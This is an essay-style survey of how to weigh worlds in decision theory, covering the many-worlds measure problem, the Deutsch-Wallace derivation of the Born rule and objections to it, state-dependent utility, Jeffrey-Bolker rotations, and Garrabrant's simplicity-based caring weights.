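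*The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) shows how much depends on whether we count branches equally or weight them by their quantum weights. After 100 measurements of particles whose up branch has weight 0.9, nearly all the branches contain about 50 ups, but nearly all the weight is in branches with about 90. The paper does not recommend counting, but it maintains that nothing in the many-worlds interpretation privileges the quantum weights either.

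The forum post *Ethics in Many Worlds* applies branch counting to everyday choices. Suppose its author can book a five-hour spa visit today or a two-hour visit in ten days, at the same price. If every branch splits into two once a day, in ten days there will be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of her, who will enjoy 2,048 hours at the spa between them, compared with five hours today. An impartial person who adds up everyone's welfare should book the later visit. If the spa kept repeating the offer, she would postpone for ever. For unpleasant things, the same reasoning favours going early. An hour at the dentist's today is better than half an hour in ten days, which would add up to 512 hours of discomfort.

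Weighting the branches restores the common-sense preference for visiting today. Each of the 1,024 copies has a weight of 1/1,024, so the later visit is worth two hours in total and today's visit is worth five. But the author finds it strange that a copy in a low-weight branch should count for so little, since it enjoys the spa as much as anyone else. (Matolcsi made a similar complaint about degrees of reality.) One commenter replied that a weight measures how many experiences there are, in a generalised sense of "how many", and not how pleasant each one is. Another thought that the weights are right only for someone who wants to add up branches this way, and that nothing in physics forces anyone to want anything.

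Some people instead conclude from branching that we should be extremely careful, because any accident that could happen will happen in some branch. Vinding (2018), in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, answers that too much caution also does harm, because it may make efforts to reduce suffering less effective and so lead to more suffering in a larger share of branches.

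Branching also causes trouble for the ethics of a person's own conduct. Lewis could answer Heller that the people who let children drown in other worlds are not Roz, but quantum branches grow out of a shared past. Pruss (2021) considers someone deciding whether to insult or comfort a suffering person. If he goes into all the branches, he will do both, whatever he decides. If the people in the branches are new people, he will do neither. The weights offer a partial answer, but only if weight matters morally. A firm decision to comfort the person presumably puts nearly all the weight in branches where he does so, and he can aim at that.

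### Caring about the whole pattern

The philosopher Huw Price thinks nobody has shown why weight should matter (*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, 2008). He imagines that a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose the left leg too or die. It seems reasonable to accept. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is now much less willing, and it doesn't reassure him to hear that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

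If there is only one world, we can run a small risk of a terrible outcome because we are confident that the victim will never exist. If there are many worlds, the victim certainly exists, and Price says that pain in a low-weight branch "is real pain, despite its weight". Greaves suggests that a low-weight successor is no less real, but that there is less of him. Price does not see why this should make the successor's welfare less important.

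Price's more general objection is that Deutsch and Wallace assume an agent only values things that happen within a branch. If all the branches are real, someone could also care about the pattern they form together. Rationality governs how people pursue what they want, but not what they want. Price compares this to a parent leaving money to seven children. The parent could give each of them $1,000, or give six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. The second option leaves no child worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair.

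Wallace replies that an agent can express much of Price's concern by giving suffering a larger negative value. If losing both legs is a thousand times as bad as regaining one is good, an agent using the usual calculation will already refuse the operation unless the legless branch has a weight below about a thousandth. Wallace argues that a rule against accepting the suffering at any weight, however small, would require the agent to distinguish a weight of zero from an arbitrarily small one, which is physically impossible. The rule would also forbid almost everything, because nearly any act leads to disaster in some branch of very small weight.

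This reply works better for the shark example than for the seven children. If every child is better off with more money, no change to the value of money within a branch will make equal shares preferable. Garrabrant's sum cannot represent the parent's preference, just as it could not represent the wish that a poem survive in at least one world.

Wallace discusses a similar case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a student prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others. Wallace asks what would stop the successor who got history from switching to physics, since switching wouldn't hurt the one who got physics. If she would switch, the student's plan violates diachronic consistency. If she wouldn't, she must value history more when she gets it as part of such a plan, and the theory can treat history under that plan as a different reward.

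### Agents who break the rule

Diachronic consistency therefore has to exclude most of Price's alternatives, and it does exclude some strange ones. The philosopher David Albert jokingly proposed that agents should multiply the weight of each branch by their body mass there, since there is more of them in the branches where they are fatter. Wallace points out that an agent who did this would want her successors to get fatter after good results and thinner after bad ones. The successors wouldn't share this wish, so she would have to hire minders to enforce their diets. Wallace allows that people sometimes have such conflicts with their later selves. But branching happens trillions of times a second, and he thinks nobody could act rationally if it constantly put them in conflict with their successors.

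The physicist J. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, doubts that the conflicts are so serious, because nobody makes decisions trillions of times a second. He describes an "Egalitarian" who wants all his descendants to do equally well. His immediate successors each care only about their own descendants, so they may undo his plans. Finkelstein sees nothing irrational in that, since parents often have concerns that their children don't share. He adds that the Born rule also requires a concern that successors don't share. An agent who follows it cares about the weight of each future branch, but her successors don't even know the weight of the branch they are in. This last point does not fully answer Wallace, because a difference in concerns causes trouble only if it leads to different choices, and followers of the Born rule agree with their successors about what to do.

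Finkelstein also tries to describe a rational agent who satisfies all of Wallace's assumptions but ignores the branch weights. This agent, the "Stoic", always expects to receive the largest reward that occurs in any branch. He knows that after any bet, there is some branch of very low weight in which a freak quantum event has put all the money in the universe in his pocket. He therefore expects to receive all of it whatever he does, and is indifferent between all bets, even though he would rather receive a dollar than nothing.

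The Stoic breaks no rule, because someone who never prefers anything cannot have inconsistent preferences. Wallace's theorem even applies to him, if we give every reward the same value. One could exclude him by also assuming that people who prefer a dollar to nothing must prefer a sure dollar to sure nothing. Most of us would accept this, but Finkelstein objects that we would be adding the assumption to get the Born rule, when the original aim was to derive the rule from quantum mechanics alone. We normally ignore freak events because they are improbable, so an argument for treating weights as probabilities cannot begin by assuming that low-weight branches are negligible.

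Baker finds a similar circularity at an earlier stage of the argument, which depends on decoherence to separate the branches. But the proofs that decoherence occurs rely on the Born rule, so Deutsch and Wallace need the rule before they can say what the branches are.

Jacques Mallah makes a simpler objection in a revised version of *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008). He says that Wallace has proved only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and that the real question is whether to accept them. Wallace has defended each assumption as something any agent needs in order to act at all. A sceptic could reply that rational action might be impossible in a branching universe. Wallace answers that it is clearly possible, since the Born rule is available and satisfies all the assumptions. His answer shows that following the weights is reasonable, but not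 that people with other concerns are irrational.

Greaves thought that Deutsch's proof would not persuade anyone who cared about branching, and that it mainly shows that caring about branches in proportion to their weight is coherent. She was willing to accept as a basic principle that rational people care in this way, much as we accept that people should look after their own futures. People who don't care about their futures tend to die out, and people who ignore weights tend to die out in the heavy branches, but telling them this won't persuade either group.

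### Recent work

Some recent papers avoid rational choice altogether. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) proves that only the quantum weights remain stable when one divides the records of a measurement more finely. It presents this as a result about which weights are possible, not about how anyone should bet. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) adds the Born rule to the many-worlds interpretation as a further law.

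According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), Saunders has returned to counting branches, but only after dividing them so that they have equal amplitudes. The paper objects that this rule does not follow from the basic principles of quantum mechanics. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) discusses a different theory, with a definite collection of worlds, in which the fraction of worlds that enter a branch equals its quantum weight. On that theory, counting worlds would lead to the same decisions as following the Born rule. These approaches may explain what the weights are, but Price could still ask why he should care less about the patient in the light branch.

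### Why the argument does not extend to all possible worlds

Even someone who accepts all of Wallace's assumptions cannot use his proof to weigh Lewis's or Tegmark's worlds. Those worlds have no amplitudes, and without amplitudes the two main steps of the proof contradict each other.

Suppose that a universe splits into a heads branch and a tails branch, and that the branches have no weights. Wallace's 2005 paper shows that the argument from symmetry still gives each branch half of the agent's concern. Now let the heads branch split in two. By symmetry, each of the three branches gets a third, so heads gets two thirds. But if splitting makes no difference, heads should still get a half. Quantum mechanics avoids this contradiction because a branch's weight is divided when it splits. The new branches are lighter than the tails branch, so the argument from symmetry does not apply to all three.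 Wallace concluded that a rule for weighing branches can be derived only if the branches are somewhat imprecise, as they are in quantum mechanics, though he warns readers not to assume that he still endorses the paper.

The weights also depend on the laws that govern the branches. *Probability in Two Deterministic Universes* extends the Deutsch-Wallace theorem to a wide class of many-worlds theories. In ordinary quantum mechanics an agent should weigh branches by the squares of their amplitudes, but in an invented classical theory called Kent's universe she should use the corresponding numbers without squaring them. Possible worlds share no laws that could determine their weights. The Game of Life and our universe, for example, follow different rules, and no physical process turns a state of one into a state of the other.

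Beings in separate worlds also have no common past. They were never one person, so a disagreement between them is not a conflict within anybody's life. Diachronic consistency is plausible for Alice because her successors are continuous with her and will carry out her plans. An agent whose decision procedure runs in many worlds does have a reason to choose one policy for all of them, but she can do so with any consistent set of weights.

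Someone who cares about all possible worlds could choose her own weight for a universe governed by quantum mechanics and still use the Born rule to divide that weight among the branches, in proportion to their squared amplitudes. Wallace's argument, if it succeeds, would justify this division, but it wouldn't determine how much weight the universe as a whole should get.

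## Can choices show whether a weight is a belief or a preference?

Two people can give a world different weights and still make all the same choices, if differences in how they value what happens there offset the difference in weight. In an expected utility sum, each world contributes its weight times the value of what happens in it. Multiplying a world's weight by a number k and dividing the value of everything in that world by k leaves its contribution the same.

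In the coin bet, heads pays $6 and tails costs $4. Suppose Ann gives each world a weight of 1/2, and a dollar is worth 1 to her in both. Ben gives the heads world a weight of 3/4 and the tails world 1/4, and a dollar is worth 2/3 to him in the heads world and 2 in the tails world.

| | Heads world | Tails world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1/2 × 6 | 1/2 × (−4) | 1 |
| **Ben** | 3/4 × 4 | 1/4 × (−8) | 1 |

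They also agree about every other bet on the coin. If heads pays only $3, both get a total of −0.5 and refuse. Nobody could tell from their bets that Ben gives heads three times the weight of tails.

The same trick works on the lottery players. Maria longed to win and Tom gave nearly all his weight to worlds in which he wins. Only Tom resigned from work before the draw, so their choices told them apart. But Maria put extra value on the win alone. Imagine a third player, Nina, who has the usual weights but for whom everything in a winning world, including a tedious month at the office, matters 9.99 billion times as much as in a losing one. Resigning is worth

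0.0000001 × 1,000 × 9,990,000,000 + 0.9999999 × (−50,000) ≈ 949,000

to her, so she resigns. This is a thousand times Tom's total of 949, and the ratio is the same for every other choice they could face. Tom has strange weights and Nina has strange values, but they behave identically.

### Savage's theory and Mr Smith

Decision theorists nevertheless often say that choices reveal a person's probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known argument for this in 1954. In his theory, an act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. Savage proved that a person whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms maximises expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. Their utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. But the probabilities are unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state.

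*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) gives an example where this assumption fails. You want to know who will win an election in a remote country, so you watch how a local expert bets. She believes a certain candidate will win, but regards him as such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her if he did. She therefore never bets on him, and you draw the wrong conclusion.

Another of Baccelli's examples comes from a letter from the economist Robert Aumann to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will cure her or kill her, and he thinks the chances are even. If she lives, a prize of x dollars is worth x to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and the same prize will be worth only √x. He can bet on her death, or on an event with a probability of 1/10 that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the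 other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on her death.

This violates Savage's fourth axiom, under which the size of the prize should not affect which event a person would rather bet on. But Mr Smith isn't being irrational, because, as Baccelli points out, the axiom requires people to have the same attitude to risk whatever happens to them, and no principle of rationality requires that.

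An observer can at least tell from the broken axiom that something is wrong. Now suppose instead that a dollar would be worth half as much to Mr Smith if his wife died. He then satisfies all of Savage's axioms. If he thinks she has an even chance of living, a bet that pays a dollar if she lives is worth 0.5 to him, and a bet that pays a dollar if she dies is worth 0.25. He therefore bets exactly like someone who values money equally either way and thinks she has a two in three chance of living.

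Savage's method, however, requires something whose value is the same in every state, and choices don't show what has such a value. *State-Dependent Utilities* illustrates this with two currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, and a person is indifferent between getting a dollar in the first and getting a dollar in the second. If dollars have a constant value, she thinks the states are equally likely. If yen do, she thinks the first state is twice as likely, because she is indifferent between getting 100 yen in it and getting 200 yen in the second.

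The economist Jacques Drèze raised this problem in 1961, and Aumann, Kenneth Arrow and Edi Karni later discussed it. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) gives the general result that if someone satisfies Savage's axioms and their values can vary with the state, any set of probabilities that gives every state more than zero will fit their choices. One could even describe all such people as giving every state the same probability, however differently they behave.

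Choices still reveal a good deal about what people want. Changing the weights in this way doesn't change how a person ranks the outcomes within each state, or their attitude to risk there. But if someone's choices show no concern for what happens in a state, they may think it impossible or may not care about it. So a person who thinks that only our world exists can behave exactly like a person who thinks that all worlds exist but cares only about this one. Speakers A and B in Garrabrant's dialogue could disagree about existence and always make the same choices.

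### Asking about imaginary choices

Karni and David Schmeidler proposed recovering people's beliefs by asking about more than their actual choices. *State-Dependent Utilities* similarly uses imaginary acts in which a separate experiment determines both the state and the prize. For example, Mr Smith could imagine that a fair coin toss decides both whether his wife lives and whether he receives some money. Because the story fixes the chances, his answers reveal only how much he values money in each case. His real bets then reveal his beliefs.

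Baccelli (2015) argues that every complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) says that most of the literature considers the problem solvable only if people can influence which state occurs, but argues that it is solvable even if they can't. This matters for possible worlds, because nobody can influence which of them exist.

But it is hard to see how to use imaginary acts to interpret caring weights. The question would have to be something like "what would you prefer if a coin toss determined which of these two universes was real?" Speaker A can answer that. Garrabrant can answer it too, but he thinks "real" has no meaning here except relative to an observer, so he need not accept that his answer reveals anything about his weights. The test that separates belief from value for Mr Smith therefore depends on the notion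 of existence that Garrabrant rejects.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions, which people rank by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that getting a dog would be worth 10 to you and getting a cat 4, and that if you get one of them, it is twice as likely to be a dog. Then "I will get a dog or a cat" is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 4 = 8.

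Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, describes the main axiom, which he calls averaging. It says that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" must rank between them. To obtain probabilities, he also needs an axiom called impartiality. One can test whether two equally desirable propositions that cannot both be true are equally probable by combining each with a third proposition that is better or worse, and checking whether the combinations are equally desirable. Impartiality says that the result must not depend on which third proposition one uses. Bolker compares it to the parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get different geometries. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) have since connected this approach to Savage's, using axioms that resemble both.

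Even with impartiality, the probabilities may not be unique. Nesov explained why in 2009 using "shouldness", his term for a proposition's probability multiplied by its value. Value is therefore shouldness divided by probability. For propositions that cannot both be true, shouldness adds as probability does, and both change in the same way when the agent learns something.

Demski, developing an idea of Garrabrant's, draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability P and whose height is its shouldness. Steeper arrows represent better propositions. If we turn all the arrows through the same small angle, their order stays the same, but each has a new probability and a new value. Demski calls this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. The general formula also allows stretching and slanting. If V is the value of a proposition, then

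P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

where a, b, c and d are the same for all propositions. The ranking is unchanged if ad − bc is greater than 0 and cV + d is positive for every proposition with a positive probability. For the new probabilities to add up to 1, cV + d must also equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true.

For example, suppose A and B are the only possibilities, each with probability 1/2, and A is worth 1 and B is worth −1. If a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2, then cV + d is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

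| | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| **B** | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

A certainty is worth 0 in both descriptions, since 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0, so A still ranks above a certainty and B below it. An optimist who cares little whether A happens and dreads B has the same preferences as someone who considers A and B equally likely and equally important.

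Jeffrey and Bolker's theory leaves less freedom than a version of Savage's in which values can vary with the state. That version lets us choose a separate k for each state, while Jeffrey and Bolker's theory requires the same four numbers for every proposition. The condition that cV + d must be positive can remove even this freedom. With c = 1/2 and d = 1, it fails for any proposition worth −2 or less. If some propositions are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, c has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique. But Garrabrant thinks values are bounded, which would allow rotations.

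### Doubts about the rotation

A rotation can have odd effects on beliefs about one's own choices. In one of Demski's examples, a traveller can take the left or the right path. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In another, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a nice village (0.5). If each of the four combinations of world and path has a probability of 1/4, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25.

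With the same a, b, c and d as before, going left is worth 2/9 and going right −2/7, so the traveller still goes left. But the probability of being in the world with the golden city is now 2/3 for a traveller who goes left and 2/7 for one who goes right, so the choice of path is evidence about where the paths lead. One reader asked how such a correlation could arise. Demski agreed that it was weird but said it follows from the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. Another reader replied that the traveller already believes her choice has nothing to do with which world she is in, and that this belief should constrain her probabilities. That belief is a good reason to prefer the original description, although her choice of path doesn't reveal it.

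Demski also mentions that the theory requires agents to compare any two propositions, including ones about things they can't control. Garrabrant's speaker B has such preferences about the Game of Life, but nobody could observe them in B's choices.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy finds the framework interesting but is not persuaded by Demski's case for using it instead of assigning values to complete worlds. Kosoy thinks the framework still needs an account of the language in which agents express propositions and of how observations change desirability.

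Demski and Kosoy also disagree about values that no computer can calculate. Suppose an agent cares only about whether someone ever presses a certain button. Checking day after day can never prove that nobody will press it, but Demski points out that the agent may still be able to calculate the probability of a press. Kosoy answers with a case in which someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button when the program stops. A computer can calculate the probability of a press by any given day, but not the probability that one ever happens. These doubts concern whether to adopt the theory and do not affect the mathematics of the rotation.

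### What the equivalence proves

Nesov concludes that the starting probabilities are part of an agent's preferences, and that nothing about them is inherently a matter of knowledge. He later qualified this by saying that we can treat an agent's probabilities and values as two parts of one description if we already know how it would decide in every case. If we know only the world and have a vague idea of how to act in it, he says, probability is much more separate. Demski thinks the rotation makes it somewhat more natural to see probabilities as measures of caring.

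This seems to claim too much. A rectangle with an area of 12 could have sides of 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, but length and width are still different things. One of Demski's readers mentioned a more realistic example from finance. Suppose a recession has a probability of 1/5, and a dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a recession as in good times. The recession then gets a weight of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and good times get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so traders can price assets as if the probability of a recession were 0.4/1.2 = 1/3, while still believing that it is 1/5.

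Another test is whether each description still works when a person's interests change. Suppose Carla has a bet on one of two fair coins and cares about nothing else. Winning is worth 1 to her and losing −1. With the rotation used above, her coin has a 3/4 chance of landing the way she wants. Now she moves her bet to the other coin. However we rotate her new preferences, the original coin has an even chance, because it no longer affects anything she values. The rotated description therefore implies that she changed her belief about the original coin when she moved her bet, without learning anything about the coin, whereas on the ordinary description she thought both coins were fair all along.

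This counts against taking the rotated numbers as Carla's beliefs, but not against caring weights in general, because Garrabrant could give each of the four combinations of results the same weight before and after she moves her bet. He can describe her as caring equally about the four worlds, and speaker A can use the same numbers to describe her as thinking them equally likely.

Because of this equivalence, observing how people behave cannot refute the caring view. It cannot refute the belief view either, since A can say that B's caring weights are really beliefs. In the comments on Fallenstein's post, kokotajlod complained that one can make almost any theory fit normal behaviour by choosing suitable values.

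### Risk when every world is real

The two views could still lead to different choices, since Garrabrant allows that risk aversion might make him care less about complicated universes if only one universe existed.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, a simple one with a weight of 0.9 and a complicated one with a weight of 0.1. Dora must choose one of three plans for saving lives, and she considers saving twice as many lives to be twice as good.

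| Plan | Saved in simple world | Saved in complicated world | Value if both are real | Value if one is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Long shot** | 0 | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
| **Good odds** | 12 | 0 | 10.8 | 9.72 |

If both worlds are real and the weights measure how much she cares, she can add up the weighted results. The long shot is best, with 0.1 × 120 = 12. It involves no chance, because 120 people in the complicated world are certain to live.

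If only one world is real and the weights are its chances of being drawn, the long shot has a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. Some philosophers think that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. Suppose Dora does this by squaring the chance of getting more than the worst outcome. The long shot is then worth 0.1² × 120 = 1.2 and the good odds are worth 0.9² × 12 = 9.72, so she chooses the safe plan. Her choice therefore depends on whether 0.9 and 0.1 are caring weights or probabilities.

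The wish that a poem survive in at least one world can have a similar effect. Suppose its survival somewhere is worth 100, and there are two worlds of equal weight. A free copy preserves it in only one world, while preserving it in both costs 1. If both worlds are real, the free copy is enough, and paying for more reduces the total from 100 to 99. If only one world is real, the free copy is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so paying is much better, at 99.

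Could someone watching Dora tell which hypothesis she believes? Suppose she prefers the safe plan to each of the others. Let s and c be the amounts (weight times value) that one life in the simple world and one in the complicated world add to her total. If she follows Garrabrant's rule, she prefers the safe plan to the long shot only if 10s + 10c is more than 120c, so s must be more than 11 times c. She prefers it to the good odds only if 10s + 10c is more than 12s, so s must be less than 5 times c. No weights satisfy both conditions, and moving a factor of k between weight and value doesn't help, because it leaves s and c unchanged.

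Her choices would therefore rule out Garrabrant's sum, provided she counts saving twice as many lives as twice as good. But they wouldn't show that she believes in only one world. She might believe both are real and think it unfair to save many people in one and nobody in the other, like the parent in Price's example who wants to treat seven children equally. The same formula with squared weights could express either attitude. To find out which she has, we would have to ask whether she objects to the chance that nobody is saved, or to the certainty that nobody is saved in one of the worlds.

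## Why should simple worlds count for more?

Garrabrant's rule leads to ordinary behaviour only if simple worlds get more weight than complicated ones. In an example from *Probabilities are not the right concept*, the laws of nature in one world make the sun rise every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Until then, its inhabitants see exactly what people see in a world where the sun keeps rising. If both worlds are real and a person cares about them equally, in May 2026 she has as much reason to stock up on lamps as to plan her summer. There is a similar world for every other date and every other kind of disaster, so she would have hardly any reason to plan for a normal summer. Simplicity weights prevent this because a law with a special date in it takes more bits to write down than a law without one, so worlds with such laws get less weight.

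### How steep the weights are

Under the universal prior, each extra bit in a world's description halves its weight, so twenty extra bits divide it by about a million. Twenty bits is only two and a half letters of ordinary computer text. Yet an agent with these weights would rather save one life in the simpler world than a million in one whose description is twenty bits longer.

Garrabrant's speaker B still hoped, though "not nearly as much", that the creatures would survive under a rule that takes millions of bits to write down. Under strict simplicity weights, that phrase is a huge understatement, because a million extra bits divide a world's weight by a number with more than 300,000 digits.

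The agent also has to weigh places within worlds. A short program can run every possible program by doing one step of the first, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on. The world it generates is very simple, but it contains every world that a computer could generate, including the complicated ones. A commenter on Garrabrant's dialogue concluded that complicated worlds can't matter less than this simple one, because they are part of it. Garrabrant answered that it takes extra bits to specify which part to look at, and that a world full of people can matter more than any one of them. So, as with UDASSA's pointers, someone who is hard to locate counts for little, even in a world with simple laws.

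### The charge of unfairness

Several readers thought that this wrongs people who live under complicated laws. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo (commenting as kokotajlod), granted that such people might be less beautiful in some abstract sense, but said that if he could help them, he should, and he ought to feel bad if he didn't. Elsewhere he suggested that Garrabrant would once have condemned a preference for people in simple worlds as "physics racism".

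Another commenter thought that Garrabrant had conflated two kinds of preference. People may find simple laws elegant, and they also care about other people, but what they care about in a person has little to do with physics. Very different laws could produce nearly identical people. If simple worlds were more real, it might be reasonable to care less about people in complicated ones, but Garrabrant had given up that justification.

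Garrabrant replied that the charge assumes a way of measuring fairness. He said he was comparing two infinite groups of worlds, neither of which is a definite number of times larger than the other, rather than weighing one person's happiness against that of a million others. If the simple worlds and the complicated worlds are lined up in two endless rows, one can match the first million simple worlds with the first complicated one, the next million with the second, and so on. This uses every world and suggests that there are a million simple worlds for each complicated one. But one can also use every world by matching a million complicated worlds with each simple one.

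This shows that treating the two groups equally has no definite meaning. The critics were talking about individuals, though, and giving two people the same weight has a clear enough meaning. But nobody can give infinitely many people the same weight and still have a finite total. So some inequality is unavoidable, but this doesn't explain why it should depend on simplicity.

### Counting tapes

Dai, who joined the discussion, suggested an explanation by asking how someone would try to avoid physics racism. This person can influence only things that change over time, which Dai treats, roughly, as computations. Suppose each computation starts from an endless tape of 0s and 1s, which a computer reads from the left. To avoid favouring any tape, the person gives half of her caring to the tapes that start with 0 and half to those that start with 1, then splits each half equally by the second bit,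 and so on.

Suppose the computer generates a simple world whenever the tape begins with 010, and a complicated world whenever it begins with 1011001. In both cases it never reads the rest of the tape. We can count the tapes that lead to each world if we look at only the first 10 or 20 bits:

| | Tapes of 10 bits | Tapes of 20 bits | Share of all tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple world (3-bit program)** | 128 | 131,072 | 1/8 |
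| **Complicated world (7-bit program)** | 8 | 8,192 | 1/128 |

The simple world's program is four bits shorter, so that world gets 2⁴ = 16 times as much weight, however long the tapes are. If the program were 20 bits shorter, the simple world would get about a million times as much. Although the person cares equally about all the tapes, she ends up with the weights of the universal prior.

Dai thought some people might find this easier to accept, because they don't have to care less about anyone and can say instead that people in simple worlds have more copies. Garrabrant relies on the same argument but would not talk about "more copies", because he thinks the only measure of how many there are is the one he himself assigns. He sees an even spread over tapes as the closest he can get to valuing all worlds equally. He admitted that this did not feel like a satisfactory explanation of where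 his weights come from, but he had seen no better explanation of where anyone's values come from.

Garrabrant's version is more consistent with a measureless multiverse, but it answers the charge of unfairness less well. If every tape had its own group of people, giving tapes equal shares would be fair to them. If tapes are only a way of describing worlds, spreading weight evenly over them is as arbitrary as spreading it evenly over a constant of nature rather than over its square. Someone in the complicated world could reasonably ask why tapes should get equal shares when worlds don't.

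One reader tried to avoid such choices by suggesting that simple worlds matter more because other worlds simulate them more often. Garrabrant thought this was circular. Saying that most worlds run simple simulations already requires a measure of "most", and the natural reason to believe it is that simple simulations are simpler to run.

### Should unread tape count?

The count in the table treats two tapes as different even if they differ only in bits that the computer never reads. Two commenters on Garrabrant's dialogue argued about whether this is legitimate. One defended it, and Abram Demski agreed, saying that years of work on how to weight programs had shown it to be the best approach. The other said that theorists disagree about it, and tried to reach the same result while counting each distinct world only once.

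That argument relies on tiny exceptions to the laws of nature. For example, a world could have the usual laws, except that if two photons collide at a certain place one afternoon in the year 3243, three photons come out. Its inhabitants would almost certainly never notice. Suppose we consider only worlds whose descriptions take 150 bits. If the basic laws take 100 bits, 50 are left for exceptions, which allows up to 2⁵⁰ variants. If the basic laws take 120 bits, only 30 are left, which allows up to 2³⁰ variants. So there could be about a million times as many worlds that seem to follow the simpler laws, just as in the tape count.

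If this worked, it would fully answer the charge of unfairness, because every world would have the same weight. But the opponent pointed out that an exception could just as easily put a giant black hole every ten light years, so one would have to show that unnoticeable exceptions are common enough. There are also very many worlds of pure noise, because a short program can copy the rest of its tape into the world.

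The argument has a further problem if there are infinitely many worlds. Each even number can be matched with ten odd numbers of its own, but it doesn't follow that a randomly chosen whole number is probably odd. The commenter who proposed the tiny exceptions thought the result would carry over from finite lengths to infinity, but Garrabrant doubted that equal weights make sense unless the multiverse is finite. Garrabrant's objection seems right, because the comparison of 2⁵⁰ with 2³⁰ depends on a fixed limit of 150 bits. Counting unread tape needs no such limit, but it again raises the question of why tapes should get equal shares.

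### Which programming language?

The number of bits needed to describe a world also depends on the programming language. Matolcsi's friend, who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, could use a language in which putting Bigfoot there is a basic command. In that language, a very short program can describe a world with the usual laws of physics and Bigfoot in the next room.

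The *invariance theorem* limits how much the language can matter. Suppose A and B are general-purpose languages, so that each can express any computation. Then someone can write an interpreter for B in A, which is a program that reads B programs and carries them out. If the interpreter takes c bits, any B program of n bits becomes an A program of n + c bits. Write K for the length of the shortest program that generates a world w. Then

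K in A ≤ (K in B) + c

for every world w, and c is the same for all of them. The world's weight in A, if we count only the shortest programs, is therefore at least 1/2ᶜ of its weight in B. The same holds in the other direction, with a constant that depends on the interpreter for A in B. So if one world is simpler than another by more than the two constants combined, it is simpler in both languages.

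The theorem doesn't give the size of the constants. If each interpreter takes 500 bits, one world could be 900 bits simpler than another in the first language but more complicated in the second language. Someone can also invent a language that favours any world they choose. Kokotajlo noted that counting tapes doesn't avoid this problem, because the computer that reads them has to use some language. Garrabrant agreed that description length is a "man-made construct".

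Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer that, given unlimited evidence, people who use different languages will end up making the same predictions. Matolcsi replies that his evidence is limited, and he still needs to know whether he will be eaten if he goes next door. The defenders' answer helps even less with some caring weights. If two people disagree about how much the creatures in the Game of Life matter because they measure simplicity in different languages, no observation of our world will bring them closer to agreement.

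Someone who treats the weights as preferences at least doesn't have to find the correct language, because she can use her own. But this turns every disagreement about languages into a disagreement about values, and Kokotajlo thought this would be true even of a disagreement between physicists who expect different results from a new particle collider.

### Could the same defence justify anything?

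Kokotajlo's main objection was that people can make almost any theory fit ordinary behaviour by choosing suitable values. He had tried to believe in the measureless multiverse two years earlier, but could not answer this objection.

To illustrate it, he imagined someone who believes a teapot is orbiting between Mars and Jupiter. Suppose the universe is so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere in it. Then infinitely many copies of this person live in solar systems that have such a teapot. The believer can say he values those copies more than all the others. He doesn't think any one of them matters more than anyone else, but his measure over the copies gives most of the weight to the ones with teapots. Kokotajlo asked Garrabrant how this differed from giving more weight to simple worlds.

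Garrabrant answered that there is no objective difference, just as there is no objective reason why killing is bad. From his own point of view, killing really is bad, and his thinking so is not what makes it bad. He said simple worlds are likewise more important from his point of view, and would remain so even if he changed his mind.

Kokotajlo still counted this against the theory. If the same trick can reconcile nearly any set of beliefs with normal life, then compatibility with normal life is no evidence for the measureless multiverse. He is right, but Garrabrant can accept this. Garrabrant was mainly answering the complaint that nobody could live sensibly if existence meant nothing, and to answer it he only needs to describe one consistent set of weights that lets people live sensibly.

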